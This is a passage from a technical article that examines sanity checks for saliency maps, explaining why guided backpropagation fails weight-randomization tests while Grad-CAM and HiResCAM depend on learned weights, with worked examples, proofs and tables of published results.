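The maps therefore looked similar after randomization, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. This is largely because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. An MNIST digit has a background of exactly zero, so gradient times input is zero there whatever the weights, and the digit's shape remains visible. If a map shows only how strongly each pixel is marked, a viewer could mistake the random network's map for a real explanation. Showing positive and negative values in different colors makes the problem easier to notice,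 though Adebayo and colleagues warn that the input's structure stays prominent even then.

The label test gave similar but less clear-cut results in the published comparisons, which use the small networks. Input-gradient maps changed substantially, as did those from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still had positive values across most of the digit, and the marked parts looked plausible on casual inspection. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the input, but the signs of their values changed.

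The usual summary is that the input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients doesn't fit clearly into either group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a table of published results in which integrated gradients passes both tests, which is accurate for the signed values but not for the picture a user would see. The table gives the Grad-CAM family only a partial or variant-dependent pass on the weight test and no result on the label test, with a warning that results depend on the implementation, network and dataset.

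### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network or labels, so its output would not change in either test. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images with the maps and found that some were strikingly similar. When they multiplied the photograph by the detector's output, the result also resembled several of the maps.

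Edges often coincide with the features a network should be using. A bird's outline, for example, helps identify it as a bird, so a viewer who already knows the answer can see the highlighted outline as a reason for it. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. It also helps explain how guided backpropagation could look so convincing in studies where people judged only the pictures.

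They used a very small network to show how edges can appear without any learning. It applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights to a gray image, passes the result through a ReLU and adds up all the activations. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

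The nine values of $a$ around a pixel determine its gradient. In a uniform patch of sky, these values are all 1 or all 0, so every pixel there has the same gradient, either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Where the sky meets a roof, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient takes other values. The roofline therefore shows up in the map even if the nine weights are random.

The edges and the maps look alike, which is suggestive, but two of the reviewers asked for a numerical comparison, such as a simple correlation. The third reviewer's objection is harder to answer, because a network with a single convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector followed by pooling, so a map of edges may be a correct explanation of it. The case against guided backpropagation does not depend on the comparison with an edge detector, since it is based on the randomization tests, in which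 the map stayed the same while the network changed.

### Where structural similarity disagrees

One plot in the study by Adebayo and colleagues complicates the good result for Grad-CAM. When they measured the maps from Inception v3 by SSIM, Grad-CAM clustered at the high-similarity end with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the test. They mention the cluster in the caption, but in the main text they call Grad-CAM sensitive without discussing it.

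The coarseness of the maps probably explains at least part of this. The last feature maps of Inception v3 are 8 by 8 and the image is 299 by 299, so one step of the grid covers about 37 pixels. SSIM compared windows only 5 pixels wide. Inside such a window, an enlarged Grad-CAM map is usually almost flat whether the network is trained or random, so the pattern factor is near 1. The score then depends mainly on the brightness factor, which falls only slightly when the average values differ. Two windows with averages of 0.5 and 0.3 score 0.88, and two windows where both maps are zero score 1.

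*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found the same effect in coarse maps from a small transformer, comparing maps of 28 images before and after randomizing all the model's parameters. For a token-based version of Grad-CAM, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other, was 0.919, but the rank correlation was 0.028. The top 10 percent of positions overlapped by 0.189, against about 0.10 for unrelated rankings. The cosine similarity was high mostly because the maps are smooth, while the other two measures show that the order of the regions had changed almost completely.

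A larger rerun of the cascading test, in *Playing the network backward* (2026), supports the view that Grad-CAM maps change when the network's weights are randomized. It used 565 ImageNet photographs and deliberately left out SSIM, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues. The table gives the average similarity between maps from the trained network and maps from a copy with all convolutional and fully connected layers randomized. The rank correlations use absolute values.

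| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank | ResNet-50, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 | 0.129 | −0.502 | 0.151 |
| LayerCAM | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.266 | 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |

Grad-CAM is close to zero on both networks, and so is the input gradient on VGG-16. The value of −0.502 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 is not better than a value near zero, because it means the two maps are still related. Regions with high values in the trained network's map tend to have low values in the random network's map. The normalization layers of ResNet-50 kept their trained values, unlike those of Inception v3 in 2018, so the random copy was only partly random.

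The rerun also includes a clear case where HOG correlation is misleading. LIME, which scores whole patches of an image, kept a HOG correlation of 0.864 on VGG-16, but its rank correlation was only 0.257. LIME takes the outlines of its patches from the photograph, so they stay the same regardless of the network's learned weights.

The Guided Grad-CAM result has a different problem. If Grad-CAM changes a great deal and guided backpropagation stays the same, the product of the two maps should keep its fine edges, but the strength of those edges should shift across the image. One reviewer of the version Adebayo and colleagues submitted noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. In one example, the Guided Grad-CAM map had nonzero values in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, which is impossible for a product.

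The published paper defines the product correctly, but it still reports no change for Guided Grad-CAM. This makes the 2018 evidence on the combined map weaker than the evidence on guided backpropagation. That gives little reason to trust the combined map, however, because the stripes and whiskers inside the selected region still come from guided backpropagation, and multiplying them by a coarse map does not make them better evidence of what the network learned.

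The best-supported comparison in the 2018 data is between the input gradient, which changed, and guided backpropagation, which did not. Both are pixel-level maps with the same resolution. The data also support the claim that Grad-CAM depends on the learned weights, mainly because its maps visibly changed, and rank correlations from the 2026 rerun support it too. The data do not show that coarse maps in general are more sensitive than pixel-level ones, since the input gradient is a pixel-level map and passed the test. They also do not show how much more Grad-CAM changes than guided backpropagation, because the measures respond differently to smooth and detailed maps. One could compare the two fairly by averaging the guided backpropagation maps down to Grad-CAM's 8 by 8 grid before measuring, and using Grad-CAM maps of unrelated images as the baseline for zero similarity.

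### The test in current use

Papers that use heatmaps now routinely include the weight test. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) built a small convolutional network that recognizes diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. They trained it on photographs taken against a uniform background, so it might have relied on the background or on outlines. In the trained network, the Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the damaged part of the leaf. When they randomized the classifier and the last stage of the network, the maps became nearly uniform, with no trace of the leaf.

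Mandal and colleagues conclude that the localization comes from the learned weights rather than from edges in the photograph. Their example maps support this, although they report no similarity score and left the earlier stages trained. The result does not establish that the prediction depended on the highlighted tissue. In the same study, removing the highest-ranked pixels first did not make the prediction collapse faster than removing pixels at random.

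The test's result can depend on how many layers the cascade randomizes. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to another crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. With only the classifier layer randomized, the rank correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Randomizing the last feature block as well left SmoothGrad at 0.81. SmoothGrad fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the randomization reached the earlier blocks, while Grad-CAM ended at 0.18. Reporting only full randomization would therefore have made the two methods look similar. *FedXCrop* counts SmoothGrad's result as a partial failure and advises caution about its otherwise good localization scores.

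The test's result depends on the network as well as the method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation on three object detectors. After randomizing the weights, they scored the visible change in the maps for 15 detections, with higher scores for more change. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 but 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for the guided rule to act on, so the map is just the input gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even though the center of the pattern had moved. A failure on one network is therefore a reason to test the method on others, but it doesn't show that the method will fail on them too.

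Newer methods can still fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines. Maps this similar in both outline and sign show almost no dependence on the randomized weights. The paper uses the test as one of several diagnostics, partly because of the shortcomings Binder and colleagues describe.

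Researchers have also applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, which try to break a language model's activations into understandable features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A second language model described each feature and then tried to recognize from the description where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, its scores were similar for trained and random models. The features did differ, so the score was at least partly at fault. Those from random models mostly responded to single words or word fragments, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words or fragments in later layers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026),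 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behavior through its features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

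## Why Grad-CAM reacts to changed weights and guided maps barely do

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a signed weight, and randomizing the last layers of a network changes those weights directly. Guided backpropagation sends a signal from the class score back through every layer to the image, discarding negative values at each ReLU. The signal that reaches the image carries almost no information about the layers nearest the class score, which contribute most to distinguishing classes.

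### New weights on the same feature maps

In the cat and dog example, the trained weights for "cat" are 2 and −1. Suppose a random draw replaces them with −0.5 and 1 while the feature maps stay the same. The table omits the division by the number of positions, which scales every value equally.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum, trained weights | Map, trained weights | Sum, random weights | Map, random weights |
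|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highlight moves from the cat at the top left to the dog at the bottom right. The other two corners are zero whatever the weights, because neither channel is active there. New weights can only move the highlight among places where some feature map is already active.

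A random draw can also leave the map unchanged. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the map is equally likely to mark only the cat, only the dog, both or neither. In the quarter of draws where it marks only the cat, rescaling makes it identical to the trained map. Such coincidences are much less likely with hundreds of channels, but they are a reason to average the test over many images.

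The same limit holds in a full-sized layer. If the channel weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the value at position $(i,j)$ before the final ReLU has mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_k \big(A^k_{ij}\big)^2$$

With random weights, the weighted sum at each position is equally likely to be positive or negative, but its size depends on how active the position is. A random map is therefore a patchy selection from the active parts of the image, and it will share some dark areas with the trained map.

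The apple leaf results in *FedXCrop* fit this account. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 after the classifier was randomized and 0.37 after the last feature block was randomized too. It fell to 0.15 only when the randomization reached the middle blocks. The remaining similarity may come from the intact layers, which still determine where the late feature maps can be active, though the study did not test this explanation.

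### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues worked out what guided backpropagation produces in a network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. Take a single patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w$ is active on the patch if $w^Ty$ is positive, and each active filter adds a copy of its own weights to the map, multiplied by the signal from above. Random filters that are active on a patch resemble it on average, since otherwise the product would not be positive. If the filter weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then

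$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^Ty>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The active filters therefore average to the pattern of the patch. In guided backpropagation, every signal from the layer above is positive or zero, so the copies of this pattern add up and the patch reappears. In ordinary backpropagation, about half the signals are negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

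A patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0 shows the difference. Of the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two are active on it. The map's first value is the sum of their signals, and its second is the difference. If both signals are positive, the first value is always positive and the second averages zero over many draws, so the average map reproduces the patch. If the signals can have either sign, both values average zero.

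Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, the guided map approximates the input image regardless of the chosen class. With 3-by-3 filters over three color channels, an error below 0.1 takes on the order of a thousand filters. The filters must be small for this to work. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a tabby cat clearly, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller copy of the image, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

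Training does change the guided map, mainly by removing parts of the picture. The first layer of a trained network responds mostly to edges, so flat patches activate few filters and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers block further patterns. With fully random weights, VGG-16 produces a guided map that contains every fine detail of the photograph, but the trained network's map is missing much of the background.

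Nie and colleagues tested which layers matter by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and leaving the rest random. Each additional group of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random.

They attribute this to the weights entering the first fully connected layer, which have nearly the same distribution across units. If backpropagating from each unit produces almost the same picture, any mixture of those pictures with positive weights will also look almost the same. This explanation is weaker than the proof for random networks, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but have the large ones on different feature maps.

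### How the last layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, measured this loss of information directly. They started the backward pass from random signals at a late layer instead of from a class score, and compared pairs of unrelated signals as they moved toward the image. Under guided backpropagation and most other modified rules, the cosine similarity of the two signals rose to at least 0.99. When two unrelated signals produce practically the same map, it is impossible to tell from the map which signal it came from.

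Arithmetic without negative numbers produces this effect quickly. Suppose a layer turns a signal $(a,b)$ into $(2a+b,\;a+2b)$. The signals $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ start with a cosine similarity of 0.

| Layers passed | First signal | Second signal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

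Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a rule multiplies the signal by non-negative numbers at every layer, a long chain of layers always ends in a single direction. The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which multiplies by ordinary weights, some of them negative, and then removes the negative results. For this method, the evidence comes from measurements by Sixt and colleagues and the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

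Later work supports the link between discarding negative values and losing class information. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation* (2020) compares maps for different classes. Only Grad-CAM's maps depend on the class, and it is the only method compared that is not restricted to positive values. *Hidden Monotonicity* traces the stability of its SplitLRP maps to weight matrices without negative entries, which make the propagated values grow so large that changes in the last three layers of VGG-16 have little effect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that each existing theory explains only some of these behaviors and proposes a single explanation for them. The theory is still developing, but several independent experiments support the basic observation.

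Grad-CAM reacts to changed weights because it uses ordinary gradients, keeps the negative ones until it has added up the feature maps, and stops at a late convolutional layer.

Sixt and colleagues also corrected the 2018 result. They confirmed that a bug in the code used by Adebayo and colleagues kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. The published claim that these maps stay the same even when every weight is random is therefore too strong. Guided maps do change when the early layers are randomized, as the missing background in the trained VGG-16 already suggested. They still fail the test, because a method whose maps don't depend on the last layer cannot explain why the network scored one class above another.

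### What should happen to the product

Guided Grad-CAM ought to react to new weights because it multiplies the guided map by the coarse Grad-CAM map, which changes with them. Suppose the guided map is 5 at a stripe on the cat and 6 at the dog's eye. With the trained weights, the rescaled coarse map is 1 at the cat and 0 at the dog, so the products are 5 and 0. With the random weights from the table, the coarse map is 0 at the cat and 1 at the dog, so the products are 0 and 6, and the result shows the dog's eye instead of the cat's stripe.

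Sixt and colleagues observed similar behavior in a related method. For the fully connected layers of VGG-16, it uses a rule that keeps negative values, and for the convolutional layers it uses a mostly positive rule. When they randomized the weights, the maps changed only in local strength. The late layers could brighten or dim a region but not bring out different details within it. A correctly computed Guided Grad-CAM map should behave the same way.

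Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless reported that Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. The confirmed bug explains part of this, but only for the early layers. The coarse Grad-CAM factor should already have changed when only the last layers were random. A reviewer noticed impossible values in the submitted maps, which suggest a second error, but nobody has shown that the final figures contained it. Three further explanations are plausible, but they are inferences.

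One possible explanation is that the coarse maps were broad. If the trained and random coarse maps both cover most of a bird, its outline survives when each is multiplied by the guided map. This is more likely when the background is blurred, because the guided map then has few edges outside the bird. Even a random coarse map covering the whole photograph would then yield a product that shows only the bird.

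The similarity measures may also have missed the change. SSIM compared windows 5 pixels wide, in which the coarse map is almost constant, so the two products differ there by little more than a scale factor. A strong edge that loses half its strength still scores about 0.8. A faint edge with a variance of 0.001 scores about 0.78 even if it disappears, because the constants in the formula outweigh it. HOG correlation compares edge directions, which a scale factor does not change.

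The signed rank correlation has a similar weakness. A coarse map has no negative values, so multiplying by it never reverses a pixel's sign. If half the pixels are positive, the coarse map is above zero everywhere, and the two products share only the sign of each pixel, their rank correlation would still be 0.75.

Finally, Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map before comparing it. If randomizing the weights weakened the coarse map by the same factor everywhere, rescaling would restore the original map exactly. But rescaling cannot hide a highlight that moves from one animal to another.

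These explanations lead to different predictions, so a rerun with corrected code could distinguish between them. Photographs of two animals would work best, because a change in the coarse Grad-CAM factor should move the detail from one animal to the other. Until someone does this, it is safer to assume that the region Guided Grad-CAM highlights depends on the learned weights about as much as Grad-CAM's does.

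### Noise and strong activations

Binder and colleagues object to scoring methods by how much their maps change. Their proof that SSIM favors noisy maps applies directly to the input gradient, because gradients in deep ReLU networks closely resemble noise statistically.

This weakens any ranking of methods by the test, but the input gradient still passes. The gradient is deterministic, so the same network, image and class always give the same result. It also changes when one picks another class for the same network. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map, but they reject ranking the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

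A second objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behavior unchanged, so a faithful map should still partly resemble the original. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. The two zero corners in the cat and dog example are the simplest case.

Strong activations persist too. Suppose every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another, and a neuron adds them up with random weights. If the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

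$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(\frac{K}{\gamma}\Big),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of activations in each group. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3 percent. With ten times as many weak activations as strong ones it is still only about 10 percent. The regions that were most active before randomization will therefore usually contribute most afterward, whatever the new weights are.

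Shortcut connections are another reason a map can change little when weights are randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, because the shortcut carried most of the signal past the random layer. The network had changed only a little, so a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

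For these reasons, zero similarity is the wrong target, but a map should still change when the class scores are random. Grad-CAM can meet both requirements, since its highlight can move while the inactive regions stay dark. A better benchmark would be the similarity expected from the surviving activations alone. For Grad-CAM, one could estimate this by keeping the feature maps and drawing many sets of random channel weights.

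Binder and colleagues also doubt that a network with random upper layers is relevant to how people use a trained one. Changing the class instead of the weights avoids this problem, because the network stays fully trained and the result cannot be an artifact of randomized weights. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one on 200 ImageNet images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that lose the late layers' information and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

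### The occlusion result

The strongest challenge to critics of guided backpropagation is that, on another kind of test, it did substantially better than three methods that react more strongly to randomized weights: the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell.

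The two results are compatible because the tests require different things. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring its most detailed parts will lower the score for almost any class the network might give it. A map that redraws the object's edges can therefore do well on the blurring test without any information about the class. The gradient depends on the class, but it is so noisy that averaging it over small regions may produce a poor ranking of those regions.

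This explanation is an inference, but it can be tested. If it is right, an edge detector should also beat the gradient on such photographs, and guided backpropagation should lose its advantage on photographs of a cat beside a dog. Sixt and colleagues note that datasets with one object per image hide a map's failure to distinguish classes, and suggest that this is one reason the problem went unnoticed. Guided backpropagation may therefore be the better of the two maps for a user who only wants to know which parts of a single object carry the detail, but the occlusion result does not help a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

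### Tasks that let guided backpropagation pass

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could determine the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map from a random network may well mark the digit, as a correct map from a trained network should. The two maps then agree even though the method is not at fault. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

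They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In the first, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, a rectangle or an empty circle might appear beside the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99 percent accuracy. In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a ResNet-18 had to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. It was about 77 percent accurate.

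Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. In the third, the trained network's map marked only the relevant picture, while the maps from a random network and from one without the extra training marked both pictures. The input gradient gave similar results. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test offers no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. They do not dispute its premise that an explanation should depend on the model.

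Their results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues. In each case they compared a trained network with one whose convolutional layers were also different, and guided maps depend on those layers. In the espresso task, baboons also never determine the label, so the convolutional filters can learn to block them in every image. A guided map can show the effect of such a filter without any information from the last layer.

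A harder version of the task would randomize only the last layer, or vary from image to image which picture the network has to name. If guided backpropagation still marked the right picture, that would contradict the theory. The published examples include neither test, and Yona and Greenfeld judged them by eye. They do show that the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model is false, and that the method's failure concerns the late layers in particular.

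### Multiplying by the input

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested how much the final multiplication by the image contributes to the apparent insensitivity of integrated gradients to the weights. On an Inception network, the outline of the object survived randomization when they multiplied by the image, but without that step the maps looked random from the third layer of the cascade onward, and SSIM was almost half as high. Every method they tested that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights once they removed the multiplication.

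The averages covered only ten images, and SSIM has the bias toward noise described above. Still, the result helps explain the mixed findings on integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation is a separate case, since it has no multiplier to remove and fails because of its rule at the ReLUs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also lists a modified backward rule as a choice that commonly leads to failure on such tests.

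The finding raises the question of whether Grad-CAM has the same problem, since it multiplies its averaged gradients by the feature maps. The feature maps could carry the layout of the image into every heatmap, just as the photograph does in gradient times input. Text experiments by Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest why this does less harm. They used a language model, which represents each word by a long list of numbers, and added up the scores over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores partly canceled, so even the version with the multiplier changed almost completely after randomization. Grad-CAM also adds up its products, over hundreds of channels. This comparison is an inference, but it fits the variance formula above, in which random weights make the sign at each position unpredictable however strong the activations are.

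### Repairing the test

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two modified versions of the weight test, also called the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison. Efficient MPRT randomizes all the weights at once and, instead of using a similarity measure, checks how much more complex the map becomes. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents both versions as answers to known weaknesses in the original test, including the order in which it randomizes the layers and its choice of similarity measure. Both papers report more reliable results.

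The efficient version removes the problem of comparing smooth and noisy maps by SSIM, but because it randomizes everything at once, it cannot show whether a method ignores the last layers, which is the main fault of guided backpropagation. Guided maps might even do well on it. They contain every detail of the photograph on the random VGG-16 but leave out much of the background on the trained one, so randomization may raise their complexity for reasons unrelated to the class. Anyone choosing a map to explain a class decision would still need a separate test of the last layer.

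Binder and colleagues suggest other fixes, such as measuring change only in parts of the image to which the network responds, or leaving out what passes through shortcut connections. They admit that these are hard to define precisely and would have to be adapted to each network design. They also think randomizing the layers from the bottom up could be more informative, because it removes the strong activations that otherwise survive. The order would probably matter a lot for guided backpropagation, whose maps depend mostly on the early layers.

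A method can also pass the sanity checks because its design makes the map vanish in a random network. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class and keep only the pixels where the chosen class has the most extreme score. In a random network every class is equally likely to have the most extreme score at a pixel, so with 1,000 classes well under 1 percent of the pixels remain and the map is almost blank. In a trained network the predicted class has a much higher score than the other classes, and enough pixels remain to form a picture.

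This is a sensible way to remove evidence that classes share, but the map goes blank because the votes being counted are random numbers. The blank map does not establish that the pixels that survive in the trained network's map are the ones the network used.

### What the trust ratings may have measured

Guided maps barely change when the weights in the late layers do, which also casts doubt on the study in which workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet. The two networks differ in architecture as well as in what they learned, so a map that depended on architecture alone could still have looked different for each network. Workers could have picked out VGG-16 from that difference without learning anything about its training.

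The analysis by Nie and colleagues suggests that VGG-16 should produce a cleaner guided map than AlexNet, even if neither network has been trained. When random filters reconstruct a patch, the error grows roughly with $\sqrt{p/N}$, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter and $N$ is the number of filters. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, and that of AlexNet has 96 filters with 363 weights each, so the error for AlexNet would be about three times as large. AlexNet also moves its filters four pixels at a time, so fewer overlapping patches contribute to each pixel. This prediction extrapolates from a network with one convolutional layer, and nobody appears to have tested it on these two networks.

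A cleaner guided map would explain why most of the preference for VGG-16 did not depend on Grad-CAM. The small increase after multiplying by the Grad-CAM map could reflect learned weights, since that map depends on them, but the study cannot establish either explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map which ignores the weights may still carry information about the architecture, but they would use it only where knowing the architecture is enough to answer the question. That may be enough to choose between VGG-16 and AlexNet, because the better design was also the more accurate network, but it is not enough to choose between two training runs of VGG-16 when one has learned to rely on the background. A control for the original study would show workers maps from untrained copies of both networks. If the workers still preferred VGG-16 by about one point, the ratings would not be evidence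 of what the trained networks had learned.

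## Testing whether the network used the highlighted region

A map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight a region that the network did not use. Grad-CAM can make this error because it gives every position in a feature map the same weight, even though later layers may use only some of those positions. Randomization tests cannot detect the error because they only check whether the map changes when the learned weights do.

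### Two corners with the same activation

Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single 2 by 2 feature map, with activations of 4 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. One fully connected layer turns the map into a class score, with a weight of 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The score is 8, all of it from the top left. The gradients equal the weights, so Grad-CAM's channel weight, which is the average gradient, is 0.5.

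| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks both corners equally, although the bottom right has no effect on the score. If the 2 becomes −2, the channel weight turns negative and the map goes blank. But if the 2 moves to the bottom right, the map doesn't change, even though the score now comes entirely from that corner.

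A better channel weight would not help, because both corners have the same activation and any weight multiplies them equally. XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM both give this channel a weight of 1 and each corner a value of 4. Those values add up to the correct score of 8, but half of it is assigned to the wrong corner.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging step. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

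$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 8 and 0 for the two corners, as in the last column of the table. LayerCAM would give the same values here, but it discards negative gradients before summing the channels, whereas HiResCAM keeps them.

### When the map divides the score exactly

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. Such a layer has a separate weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ for every position of every channel, so the class score is

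$$S_c=b_c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

where $b_c$ is the bias. Each activation appears once, multiplied by its weight, so its gradient is that weight. The inner sum is therefore $H^c_{ij}$, and

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_{i,j}H^c_{ij}$$

The HiResCAM value at a position is exactly the amount that position adds to the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights over all positions before multiplying, so its values generally don't match these amounts.

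The proof covers only the last convolutional layer, and it applies to positions in the feature maps rather than pixels. Each value in the map is also a net amount across channels, so if one channel adds 3 at a position and another subtracts 3, the map shows zero there, although the network used both.

In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, HiResCAM produces the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM at the last layer, apart from scaling and the final ReLU.

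Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has the guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet. For example, suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2-a)$, where $a$ is one activation and each term is the output of a hidden unit. At $a=4$, the score is 2 and its gradient with respect to $a$ is 1, so HiResCAM gives that position a value of 4, twice the score, even though setting $a$ to zero would leave the score at 2.

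A map can also miss a region the network used. If the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, then at $a=4$ the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so HiResCAM is blank, although setting $a$ to zero reduces the score to 0. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gives class-specific maps with a guarantee for every network design. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network for which CAM or HiResCAM is exact.

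Even a map that divides the class score exactly among regions may not explain the prediction. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every class score does not change the softmax probabilities. Adding the same arbitrary pattern to every class's HiResCAM map would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged, so a bright region may hold evidence that raises every class's score equally. The paper's remedy, ContrastiveCAM, compares the maps of competing classes, much as Finer-CAM does.

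### The less accurate map looks better

To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin needed networks for which the two methods give different maps. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one linear layer without global average pooling, and trained them further on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. On 1,449 validation images, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was necessarily zero for every class, because its map equals the true contributions in these networks.

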